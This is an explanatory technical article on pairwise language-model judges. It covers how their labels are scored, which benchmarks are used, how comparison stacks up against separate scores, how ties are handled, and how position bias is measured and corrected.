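# Pairwise judging of model responses: position bias, confidence in the label, and writing a critique first

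## What a pairwise judge does and how its labels are checked

A pairwise judge is a language model that reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better response. Its choice, called the label, can be the first response, the second response or, if the developer allows it, a tie. Developers collect thousands of these labels and use them in place of human readers' opinions.

They do so because human readers are slow and expensive, and because simpler programs can mark only a narrow class of questions. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wanted to compare chat assistants on requests that have no answer key, such as a travel blog post about Hawaii. Older automatic scores measure how closely a response resembles a reference answer, but two good posts can have almost nothing in common, so these scores are little help. Zheng and colleagues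 therefore had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, compare the responses, and checked how often its choice matched a person's.

One of the two main uses of the labels is to rank models. Arena-Hard, for example, is a set of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models. According to *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), a GPT-4 judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, and the results determine the ranking.

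The other use of a pairwise judge is to produce training data. A developer samples two responses to a prompt, has the judge choose one, and stores the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response as a trio. Many such trios can be used to train a reward model, which gives any single response a numerical score, and those scores are then used to train the chat model further. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes this pipeline and also direct preference optimisation, which trains the chat model on the trios without a separate reward model. A judge's mistakes can put the wrong model at the top of a leaderboard, or teach a new model to write in whatever way the judge tends to pick.

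### One comparison, step by step

Suppose a user asks, "Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge? Answer in one sentence." One model replies, "Cold makes the starch in the bread recrystallise faster, which firms up the crumb." Another replies, "Great question! The cold air dries the bread out. Wrap it tightly, or freeze whatever you won't eat within two days." The first reply is correct and uses one sentence. The second is friendlier and adds some advice, but it uses three sentences and gives the wrong cause.

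A program pastes the question and both replies into a template below the judge's instructions, with the replies under the headings Assistant A and Assistant B. Many later projects copied the instructions that Zheng and colleagues published with MT-Bench, their set of test questions. Under these instructions, the model must act as an impartial judge and choose the assistant that follows the user's instructions and answers the question better, weighing helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It must avoid position bias (a tendency to choose the response in a given slot regardless of its content), and must not let length influence its evaluation or favour certain names. It first compares the replies and gives a short explanation, then ends with a verdict of A, B or, for a tie, C.

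The criteria of depth and level of detail are in some tension with the warning about length, since a more detailed answer is usually longer. The warning about position did not work reliably. In the same paper's tests, GPT-4 often changed its verdict when two similar answers swapped positions.

For the bread question, a judge might write that Assistant A gives the right cause in one sentence while Assistant B doesn't follow the limit and gives dry air as the cause, then end with the bracketed A. A few lines of code search the output for the bracketed letter. The code also has to track which model was in slot A, because the letter refers to a slot and the developer needs the model's name. This format is called critique-then-label, and the label can depend on the explanation, or critique, because the critique comes first. A developer can also ask for the letter alone, a format called label-only,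 which costs less.

Extracting the letter was trivial with GPT-4, and Zheng and colleagues counted no malformed verdicts from it in their position test. With Vicuna-13B, a small open model of the same period, between 22.5% and 78.8% of outputs were unusable, depending on the prompt. In many of these, the model stated its preference in ordinary prose that the program could not parse. A team that silently drops such outputs measures its judge only on the pairs where the judge kept to the format.

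### The judge as a function

The definitions below are easier to state if the judge is a function:

J(x, a, b) = (p₁, p₂, t)

Here x is the prompt, a is the response in the first slot and b is the response in the second. The output gives the probabilities that the judge picks the first response (p₁), picks the second (p₂) or declares a tie (t), which add up to 1. A single run shows only one label drawn from these probabilities. Many developers set the sampling temperature to zero, which makes the model take its most likely next word every time. A label-only judge that gives the first response a probability of 0.51 then picks it on every run, just as one that gives it 0.99 does.

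Swapping a and b ought to swap p₁ and p₂ and change nothing else. Position bias is a failure of that equality.

J depends on the instruction as well as the model, so an accuracy figure for "GPT-4 as a judge" means little without the prompt that produced it. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, define an evaluator as a model together with its prompting strategy. On a set of deliberately misleading pairs, GPT-4 was right 73.1% of the time with a plain label-only prompt and 80.8% with a short list of general rules added to the same prompt.

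### Accuracy, agreement and kappa

Accuracy is the share of pairs on which the judge's label matches the gold label, which is the label the tester takes as correct. A judge that matches the gold label on 280 of 350 pairs has an accuracy of 80%.

Random guessing between two responses scores 50% on average, but the scoring rule can change that baseline. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) shows the judge each pair in both orders and gives no credit when the two verdicts contradict each other. Under that rule, a judge that guesses independently each time would score 25%, and a random judge would score 50% only if it chose the same response in both orders. *JudgeBench* is therefore somewhat harsh in describing GPT-4o's 50.9% with a plain prompt as no better than random guessing.

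Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label, with neither assumed to be right. If a judge and a person label ten pairs and match on seven, their agreement is 70%. When several people label each pair, Zheng and colleagues define agreement as the probability that one randomly chosen rater of each type will match on a randomly chosen question. They point out that by voting with the majority, a judge can agree with people more often than people agree with each other. For example, if three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairings of people matches, so agreement among them is 1/3. A judge that votes A matches two of the three people, so its agreement with them is 2/3.

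In the best-known result in this literature, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time on the first-turn questions of MT-Bench, while the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. Both figures exclude ties, and Zheng and colleagues count a pair as a tie if GPT-4's verdict changed with the order of the responses. With ties included, the figures are 66% and 63%. The 85% figure is based on 859 votes, and the 66% figure on 1,343.

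Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for lucky matches:

κ = (o − e) / (1 − e)

The observed agreement is o. The expected agreement, e, is what the two raters would reach by chance if each used every label as often as they actually did but handed the labels out independently of the other. Kappa is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Take a judge and a person who each label 100 contests between a new model and an old one:

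| | Person prefers new | Person prefers old |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge prefers new | 84 | 6 |
| Judge prefers old | 6 | 4 |

They match on 88 pairs, so o = 0.88. Each prefers the new model 90 times, so e = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and κ = 0.06 / 0.18 ≈ 0.33. If each had preferred the new model only 50 times, with the same 88 matches, e would be 0.50 and κ would be 0.76. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) warns, about its own data, that κ can be low despite high raw agreement when one model wins most of the comparisons.

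How much the low value matters depends on how the labels are used. The judge in the table is perfect for ranking the two models, since it gives the new model the same 90% win rate as the person does. It is much worse for producing training data, because it got six of the ten pairs where the person preferred the old model's response wrong.

Kappa also doesn't fully penalize a judge whose overall labeling habits differ from the person's, because it calculates e from each rater's own label shares. *Judging the Judges* (2024) objects that this difference is part of what the tester wants to measure. Scott's pi, a similar measure, avoids the problem by pooling the two raters' shares.

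A published gap between raw agreement and kappa can partly reflect how each figure treats ties. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026 and found that raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best by kappa, had a raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but much of it probably arises because their raw agreement leaves out the pairs that people called a tie, while their kappa appears to keep them. With two evenly used labels, a raw agreement of 0.849 would give a kappa of about 0.70, not 0.511. If ties count as a third label and all three are used evenly, a kappa of 0.511 implies a raw agreement of about 0.67, close to the 66% that GPT-4 reached in 2023 with ties included.

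### Where gold labels come from

Many gold labels record what people preferred, and people often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets that included each annotator's vote. Annotators diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs and four annotators per pair, and on 24% in HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs and three to five annotators per pair. Both figures exclude pairs where no annotator had more than a slight preference. Agreement, measured by a weighted kappa, was 0.268 in MultiPref and 0.389 in HelpSteer2.

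Zhang and colleagues sorted a sample of the disagreements by cause, allowing several causes per pair, and found little support for treating them as noise that a majority vote removes. Differing tastes in verbosity played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and an unclear prompt in about a fifth of each. Errors in the responses played a part in 14% and 24%, respectively. When annotators split over taste, the majority label records which taste was more common among a handful of people. Zhang and colleagues also found that model judges tend to pick a winner on such pairs anyway, and an accuracy score then counts that choice as right or wrong.

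A judge's measured agreement with experts can depend heavily on how the tester combines the experts' votes. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical applications, cites a judge that reached 0.83 agreement with at least one expert but 0.51 with the majority of experts. Individual votes are not very firm either. When Zheng and colleagues showed their human raters a GPT-4 judgment that contradicted their own, the raters were willing to change their choice in 34% of cases. Lambert and colleagues note that disagreement between annotators caps accuracy at roughly 60% to 70% on older preference datasets, so a judge that scores 68% there may have almost no room to improve.

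Other gold labels rest on something that a person or a program can verify, such as whether the answer matches the key, the code passes its tests, or the text avoids the letter u. Tan and colleagues argue that difficult questions require labels of this kind, because human raters may favour a response merely because it looks more plausible or is longer. Many tasks can't be labelled this way, however. A letter of condolence, for example, has no answer key. Automatic checks also make mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that their checker had rejected some correct solutions over formatting, and they had to filter these out.

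### The test sets that recur

**MT-Bench** has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, including writing, roleplay, mathematics and coding. Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six models and used about 3,000 preference votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, as the gold labels.

**RewardBench** has 2,985 examples, each with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, covering ordinary chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Lambert and colleagues built it for reward models, but it can also be used to test pairwise judges. However, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top models, a higher RewardBench score was associated with worse results in later training.

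*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is the harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts in six domains. Most prompts have one correct response among four, so guessing scores 25% on them. A Ties domain covers questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. In the factuality domain, two language models had to agree on each gold label, so a judge is scored against the labels of other model judges.

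**JudgeBench** has 350 pairs, each with one verifiably correct and one incorrect response: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. GPT-4o wrote both responses in every pair, so style is little help in telling them apart. Tan and colleagues measured 56.6% accuracy for a GPT-4o judge with the better of two prompts. In spring 2026 Norman and colleagues measured 95.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, but they used a single judgment per pair, which is a more lenient way to score than Tan and colleagues used.

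**LLMBar** has 419 pairs that test whether a judge can tell which response follows the instruction. In the 319 adversarial pairs, the wrong response tends to be more polished, and it is often a stronger model's answer to a similar but different request. GPT-4 with a plain prompt scored 93.5% on the 100 natural pairs and 73.1% on the adversarial ones. ChatGPT did worse than chance on the adversarial pairs, partly because Zeng and colleagues had used ChatGPT-based judges to filter them and discarded the pairs those judges got right.

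Zeng and colleagues report that experts agreed on 94% of LLMBar's labels, compared with 63% for MT-Bench, against a chance level of 50%. But the MT-Bench figure includes ties, so its chance level is 33%. The fair comparison is with MT-Bench's 81% agreement without ties, which cuts LLMBar's lead from 31 percentage points to 13.

Some of these sets overlap. All 419 LLMBar pairs reappear in RewardBench, where they make up most of the 456 hard chat pairs. The sets can also give different results for the same judges. In tests of 21 judges by Norman and colleagues, kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench and from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench.

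## Choosing between comparison and separate scores, and which answers to allow

In pointwise scoring, a developer shows the judge one response at a time, asks for a score (for example, from 1 to 10), and has a program pick the response with the higher score. This can give a different winner from a direct comparison, where the judge sees both responses at once, even with the same model and the same two responses.

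### The case for comparison

A judge comparing two responses only has to decide which is better, while a judge scoring a single response needs some idea of what a 7 is and has to apply it the same way every time.

Judges often use score scales badly. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, reanalysed a public dataset in which GPT-4.1-nano had scored 480 responses, and found that 61% of the scores were exactly 0.85. Of 49 pairs of responses to the same prompt, 46.9% had equal scores. In the other 26 pairs, the higher score matched GPT-5's gold label 84.6% of the time. The judge was right on all 18 pairs that included a response from a deliberately unhelpful model, but on only four of the remaining eight.

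Stronger models have the same problem. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested the August 2025 version of GPT-5 as a judge in the common task of sampling several responses to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. On a scale of 0 to 100, two responses got identical scores 67% of the time, and the top response almost always shared its score with at least one other. When the same judge compared 7,000 pairs directly, with ties allowed, it nearly always picked a winner, and its choices were substantially better than those based on the scores.

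An older argument for comparison is that models and people disagree about what a score means. In *Aligning with Human Judgement*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens only because models overuse certain scores. When they reweighted a model's scores to match how often people used each one, the average error fell from 1.62 to 1.16 on a set of stories but rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on a set of summaries. They concluded that the model and the human raters had different standards for each score, and that the difference is smaller when the model compares responses. The result on stories suggests that overused scores were also part of the problem. Liu and colleagues' own method, which sorts responses through a series of comparisons, agreed with human ratings much better than direct scoring did.

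### When contrast misleads

Seeing small differences is only useful if the differences matter. Suppose two replies to the bread question are both correct and one sentence long, but one sounds more confident. A judge scoring them separately might give each an 8, but a judge comparing them may well pick the confident one, because nothing else sets them apart.

*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, BlackboxNLP workshop, 2025) measured how much this reduces accuracy. They ran five judges under both protocols on the 319 adversarial pairs of LLMBar, where the wrong response tends to look better, and on 1,131 human judgments from the first turn of MT-Bench. The table gives accuracy for four of the judges.

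| Judge | LLMBar adversarial, separate scores | LLMBar adversarial, comparison | MT-Bench, separate scores | MT-Bench, comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

For four of the five judges, comparison was worse than separate scores on the adversarial pairs and better on the ordinary ones. The fifth judge, Llama-3.1-8B, did better with separate scores on MT-Bench. Its adversarial result is unclear because the paper gives two different figures for its accuracy in comparisons.

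Two of these gaps are probably too large. LLMBar was filtered with ChatGPT-based judges, which puts GPT-3.5-Turbo at a particular disadvantage in comparisons. On MT-Bench, the judges gave whole-number scores, which often tie when people have a preference. Jeong and colleagues checked this on 358 chat pairs from RewardBench that have no ties, using the average of the possible scores weighted by probability, so that a judge split evenly between 4 and 5 gives 4.5. Comparison still did better, by 93.9% to 90.2% for GPT-4o and by 88.0% to 75.7% for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

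They also looked at why comparison fails on the adversarial pairs. They had a judge list the strengths and weaknesses of both responses before choosing, then read 100 cases where it chose wrongly. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the response it picked, so it gave those faults too little weight.

If the contrast between the responses causes the errors, it should help to have the judge assess each response separately before comparing them. In a method called PrePair, the judge critiques each response without seeing the other, then compares the two. This raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on the adversarial pairs from 36.1% to 54.2%. Its accuracy was only 37.6% when it wrote critiques in the same format with both responses in view. For example, one prompt asked for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. With both responses in view, GPT-3.5-Turbo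 preferred a long list of applications for its breadth. When it read the list alone, it criticized the list because the prompt had asked for a single example. However, PrePair barely improved GPT-4o's accuracy (85.9% to 86.2%), and GPT-4 did slightly worse with it on MT-Bench.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found a similar weakness in four open judges from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They took MT-Bench responses that a judge had rejected and used another model to make them more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing the facts. The rewritten responses won about 35% of the time in comparisons, but only 9% with separate scores.

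I would not read that as a fourfold difference in bias, which is why the next experiment matters more.

Some of the rewrites may have been real improvements under MT-Bench's broad criteria, and scores that often tie can't flip easily. In the other experiment, one response followed every formatting instruction and the other broke at least one. When Tripathi and colleagues made the faulty response more assertive, the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B dropped sharply in comparisons and held steady with separate scores. Coarse scores can't explain this result, because the scores had to distinguish the two responses to be accurate.

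It is less clear whether comparison creates such preferences or only reveals them. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), a study of judges that listen to speech, found that the judge SQ-LLM gave louder versions of recordings the same average score as the originals, yet picked the louder version in 59.1% of comparisons. The preference may have been present during scoring too, but too weak to change the score. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini picked winners between responses whose average scores differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. Yagubyan takes this as a sign that comparison exaggerates weak preferences. But the average scores were above 9, so they had little room to differ.

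### Results outside general chat

Lawyers seem to judge quality better by comparing documents than by scoring them against a detailed rubric. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote legal documents at three intended levels of quality, and 51 lawyers either compared them or scored them against a list of criteria. The document intended to be better won 66.9% of the comparisons but only 54.2% of the pairings by rubric score, with ties counted as half. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, against 4.7 for a rubric score. All eight model judges tested also did better with comparison.

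Much of this advantage may come from length, because the better documents were usually longer. When lawyers judged 300 pairs in which the weaker document was the longer one, the results implied that about 66% of their original preference above chance was associated with length. The rubrics also had problems, since GPT-5.4's rubric scores recovered the intended order much better once Yang and colleagues removed the point deductions.

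*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found no significant difference overall between comparison and separate scores. But Qwen 2.5 72B judged the coherence of replies clearly better with separate scores (a kappa of 0.353) than with comparison (0.245).

### Preferences that run in a circle

Comparison has another weakness that fixed scores don't share. Suppose a judge picks whichever response is better on more of three criteria, and three responses rank as follows:

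| | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best | A | B | C |
| Middle | B | C | A |
| Worst | C | A | B |

Pairwise preferences can be non-transitive even without position bias or random error. For example, a judge might pick A over B for accuracy and clarity, B over C for accuracy and completeness, and C over A for completeness and clarity. This couldn't happen if each response had a single fixed score, because if A scored higher than B and B scored higher than C, A would also score higher than C.

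Now suppose the responses come from three models, the same pattern holds on every prompt, and a leaderboard ranks the models by their win rate against a single baseline. The developer can then put any of the three models first by choosing the baseline. With B as the baseline, A comes first and C last. With C as the baseline, B comes first and A last. With A as the baseline, C comes first and B last.

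Real judges are much less extreme. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied AlpacaEval, a leaderboard with a fixed baseline. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and three models of similar strength, 8.45% of instructions gave non-transitive results. That figure includes cases where A roughly ties with B, B roughly ties with C, and A beats C, which could be two small differences adding up. Without the category for near-ties, the figure was 2.86%. When they ran each comparison in both orders, they found no cycles between models overall.

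The choice of baseline still mattered. Xu and colleagues used each of 20 models as the baseline in turn, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank with every baseline. This is a strict test, since two neighbours that swap places once both fail it. But rankings can shift even without a cycle, because the sizes of the win rates can be inconsistent with each other. For example, GPT-4-Turbo was level with GPT-4o, which had a 68% win rate against Claude 3 Opus, so GPT-4-Turbo should have had about 68% too, but it had 72%.

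One remedy is to compare every model with every other and use all the results to fit a single strength score for each model. With a correction for length, this raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%, a modest gain for many extra comparisons. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) argues that inconsistency in general matters less for rankings than it seems, because it is concentrated in close pairs, where a wrong label has little effect on the overall order. This is less reassuring for training data, because a model learns from each label separately.

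### Forced choice, ties and graded answers

A developer who chooses comparison also has to decide which answers the judge may give. In a forced choice, the judge must pick one of the two responses. Allowing ties can make the same judge look much better or much worse, depending on how the developer counts them.

Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs, each with a gold winner, in both orders. On 60 pairs it picks the same response both times, and it is right on 54 of them. On the other 40 it can't tell the responses apart and picks whichever comes first. The developer then allows ties, and the judge declares a tie in both orders on 30 of those 40.

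| Measure, averaged over both orders | Forced choice | Ties allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, ties count as wrong | 74% | 59% |
| Accuracy, ties count as half right | 74% | 74% |
| Accuracy, ties left out | 74% | 84% |
| Swap consistency, same response picked both times | 60% | 60% |
| Swap consistency, two ties also count | 60% | 90% |
| First-slot picks minus second-slot picks | 40 points | 10 points |

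The judge's position bias looks four times smaller only because most of the pairs that showed it are now ties. The judge is no better at telling responses apart than before.

Published figures vary in the same way. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), judges of search results declared ties on roughly 24% to 45% of pairs, and every judge was more than 85% accurate on the rest. Ties were more common on harder pairs, so leaving them out made the test easier. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports 56.7% accuracy on RewardBench from taking the most likely answer in each order and then combining the two, and 73.1% from combining the probabilities first. Both methods allowed the same three answers.

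Judges can fail to declare a tie when two responses are equally good. In Tripathi and colleagues' tests on such pairs, judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons, while separate scores tied 85% to 93% of the time. Allowing ties can also make a judge less consistent, because it may declare a tie in one order and a winner in the other. When Xu and colleagues allowed GPT-4-Turbo to declare ties, the number of instructions on which all three of its comparisons gave the same result after a swap fell from 301 to 210.

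A graded scale, such as "much better", "slightly better" and "equal", keeps more information. Suppose a judge calls response A much better when A comes first, and response B slightly better when B comes first. Under forced choice the two verdicts cancel out, but the grades still favour A. However, the judge again needs a stable idea of what the grades mean, and the benefit for rankings may be small. Xu and colleagues got a rank correlation of 85.4% with Chatbot Arena when they used the judge's probabilities, and 84.4% when they reduced each probability to a win or a loss.

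### Which to use

Comparison is preferable to separate scores for deciding which of two ordinary chat models gives better answers, if the judge is strong. When GPT-4o compared responses instead of scoring them, it did about two points worse on the adversarial pairs but gained more than two points on both sets of ordinary pairs. Comparison is also useful when scores bunch together, as GPT-5's did. A developer can score every response first and compare only those that tie for the top.

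Separate scores are better when the question is whether a response is good enough, because a comparison of two unsafe responses still produces a winner. Separate scores are also safer when the criterion is narrow, such as following a format, or when a model could gain by appealing to the judge's tastes. Tripathi and colleagues moved weak models well up a ranking based on comparisons just by making their answers more assertive. Small judges often do better with separate scores too. Scoring also takes fewer calls. Scoring 20 responses to a prompt takes 20 calls, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 380.

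Forced choice fits a test set whose gold labels contain no ties. Allowing ties makes more sense when people could reasonably call the responses equal, or when the labels will become training data and the developer would rather discard a pair than train on a guess. A graded scale is worth using if the developer will use the grades, for example to discard every pair where the judge has only a slight preference.

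## Testing for position bias and correcting it

To measure how much the order of two responses affects a judge's label, a developer runs every pair through the judge in both orders and changes nothing else in the prompt.

A program then translates each letter back into the name of the system that wrote the response. If the judge has to pick a winner, each pair falls into one of four groups. Here are invented results for 100 pairs, each with one response from system X and one from system Y:

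| Pick when X comes first | Pick when Y comes first | What happened | Pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | X | X won in both orders | 40 |
| Y | Y | Y won in both orders | 30 |
| X | Y | The first slot won both times | 22 |
| Y | X | The second slot won both times | 8 |

Swap consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge picked the same response in both orders, which is 70% here. The other 30 pairs show the direction of the bias. The judge picked the first slot both times on 22 of them and the second slot both times on 8, a net preference for the first slot on 14 of the 100 pairs.

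These 14 pairs are enough to change the result. If the developer had always shown X first, X would have won 40 + 22 = 62% of the pairs. If the developer had always shown X second, it would have won 40 + 8 = 48%, and Y would have looked slightly better. The average over both orders is 55%.

With 100 pairs, the standard error of the 70% consistency rate is about 4.6 percentage points, which is too large to reliably distinguish a judge with 70% consistency from one with 75%. There is stronger evidence that the judge favors one slot, because a split at least as uneven as 22 to 8 would occur by chance about 1.6% of the time if neither slot had an advantage.

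Allowing ties adds five more groups, because the judge can declare a tie in both orders or in only one. Developers should report pairs with one tie and one winner separately, since they are much less inconsistent than pairs where the winner changes. The test should also use the same prompt and output format as in practice, because a critique or a reasoning trace can change how often the judge switches its choice when the order is reversed.

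### Position bias or random variation

Some judges would change their verdict even if the developer ran the same order twice. Suppose a judge picks X with probability p when X comes first and with probability q when X comes second. The chance that one run in each order gives different winners is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

If a judge has an 80% chance of picking response A whether A is shown first or second, it has no position bias. Its verdicts will still differ on 32% of swaps, which is how often they would differ if it judged the pair twice in the same order.

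Repeating each order as well as swapping it separates the effect of order from random variation in the judge's choices. If a given response wins with probability p in one order and q in the other, the chance that a repeat changes the winner, averaged over the two orders, is p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). Subtracting this from the chance that a swap changes the winner leaves (p − q)², which is zero if order has no effect. For example, if p is 0.9 and q is 0.3, swaps change the winner 66% of the time and repeats 30% of the time, so order accounts for the other 36 percentage points.

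Random variation lowers swap consistency, but on average it adds equally to the pairs where the first slot wins twice and the pairs where the second slot wins twice. The expected difference between those two groups is p − q, however noisy the judge is. In the example above, random variation might explain some of the 30 flips, but it is unlikely to explain the 22 to 8 split.

*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four small open models as judges, with repeated runs in the same order as a control. The repeats changed none of 100 verdicts for any model. Swapping the order changed 47 for Qwen3-1.7B, 19 for Qwen3-4B, 30 for Qwen3-8B and 43 for Llama-3.1-8B, so all of these flips came from the order. The study kept only pairs where the judge followed the output format in both orders. For Llama-3.1-8B, that removed almost a quarter of the MT-Bench pairs, and nobody knows how it would have judged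 those.

Random variation matters more when the developer samples at a higher temperature. Yagubyan ran GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini 50 times each on 29 pairs at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of the runs went against the majority verdict for that pair. Most pairs were much more stable, and the medians for the two judges were 4% and 6%. But each judge went against its own majority in more than 20% of runs on eight of the 29 pairs.

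The paper describes the average as the share of evaluations that would change if someone ran them again, but that understates how many would change. If 20% of runs go against the majority and there are no ties, two runs disagree 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time.

A bigger problem with using these figures to measure random variation is that Yagubyan randomised the order of the responses across runs, so position may have caused some of the flips. The same is true at temperature 0, where the share against the majority fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes these remaining flips to small numerical differences in how the provider runs the model, but a perfectly repeatable judge with position bias would also produce flips.

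The paper's headline figure for position bias also doesn't isolate position. GPT-4o-mini preferred response A on 72% of the pairs, which Yagubyan interprets as a preference for the first slot. But GPT-4o-mini had written every response A, and GPT-4o every response B. If the order really was random, the 72% is better evidence that the judge preferred its own responses than that it preferred the first slot.

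### Small and large biases in 2026

Position bias is one of the oldest known problems with pairwise judges. Zheng and colleagues showed that swapping two responses can reverse the verdict, as did Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) in *Large Language Models Are Not Fair Evaluators*. *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Study of Position Bias* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found that the effect varies between judges and tasks and is much stronger when the responses are close in quality.

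Results from 2026 seem to conflict on whether position bias still exists. Soumik (2026), in a different paper called *Judging the Judges*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B as part of a comparison of nine ways to reduce bias. Every judge's position bias was at most 0.04, on a scale where 1 means always choosing the first slot. Soumik calls this negligible and suggests that better instruction tuning explains it.

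Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *LLMAdBench* with eight mostly newer judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judges compared two versions of a chatbot's answer, each with an advertisement in a different place. When the order of the versions was swapped, 31.4% of verdicts were inconsistent on average, and 24.4% were inconsistent even for the most stable judge.

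Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, found a still stronger effect in one model. They ran three judges at temperature 0 on pairs of summaries of the same news article. The table in the paper covers only what it calls biased samples, which leaves out ties and pairs where the judge picked the same summary in both orders. Its percentages are therefore shares of the inconsistent pairs, not of all pairs. The paper's main experiments used 1,000 pairs. The table doesn't restate that total, but if it is based on the same set, the results are as follows:

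| Judge | Inconsistent pairs | Second slot won both times | Share of inconsistent pairs | Share of all 1,000 pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 273 | 83% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 68 | 48% | 7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 794 | 87% | 79% |

As a share of all pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5's preference for the second slot is almost three times as common as GPT-4o-mini's position bias, although the two look about equally biased in the paper's percentages. Random variation can't explain Haiku's preference, because a judge that guessed would be inconsistent on only about half of the pairs, and Haiku was inconsistent on about 91%.

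### How the design of the test changes the result

The three studies used different judges, which may explain some of the disagreement. But the tests also differ in ways that could make the same judge look unbiased in one and unreliable in another.

Soumik measured position bias on 50 pairs of identical responses and allowed ties. A judge that recognises the responses as identical can declare a tie every time and get a perfect score. That score shows the judge can recognise a copy, but gives little evidence of how it behaves when two responses differ slightly and it has to decide whether the difference matters.

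The score also subtracts the share of pairs where the second slot wins from the share where the first slot wins, so opposite choices cancel out. If a judge picks the first slot in both orders on 15 pairs out of 100 and the second slot in both orders on another 15, its net bias is zero, but its swap consistency is only 70%.

Ai and colleagues count every change of verdict as an error, in either direction, including a tie that becomes a choice. Their prompt told judges to choose a tie when uncertain, so a judge near that threshold could easily declare a tie in one order and a narrow winner in the other. Their swap test doesn't judge the same order twice, so the 31.4% may also include random variation. The figure measures how unstable the verdicts are, and position bias probably accounts for only part of it.

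Their pairs are also unusually close. Both versions contain the same answer and advertise the same product, and they differ only in the advertisement's position and some of its wording. Other evidence suggests that closeness matters a great deal. Brocai and Becker had six judges compare texts that people had already rated, so they could sort the pairs by how far apart the ratings were. The texts came from CLEAR, a corpus of school texts that teachers compared for readability, and ASAP 2.0, a corpus of student essays scored from 1 to 6. The table gives results for four of the judges, where "close" and "far" are the quarters of pairs with the smallest and largest differences in human rating.

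| Judge and corpus | Consistency, close pairs | Consistency, far pairs | Inconsistent pairs won by the first slot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini, CLEAR | 66% | 96% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, ASAP | 62% | 84% | 3% |
| Ministral-3-14B, CLEAR | 73% | 97% | 89% |
| Ministral-3-14B, ASAP | 77% | 94% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B, CLEAR | 57% | 96% | 99% |
| Gemma-3-12B, ASAP | 78% | 95% | 86% |
| Gemma-3-4B, CLEAR | 9% | 46% | 100% |
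| Gemma-3-4B, ASAP | 19% | 53% | 100% |

Every judge was more consistent on far pairs than on close ones. GPT-5.4-mini flipped on about a third of the close pairs in CLEAR but on only 4% of the far ones, so a developer could get either figure from the same judge by choosing different pairs.

The direction of the bias also depended on the task. When GPT-5.4-mini was inconsistent, it almost always favoured the first slot on school texts and the second slot on essays. Four of the six judges showed this same reversal. If a developer mixed both kinds of text in one test and reported only the net bias, much of the bias would cancel out.

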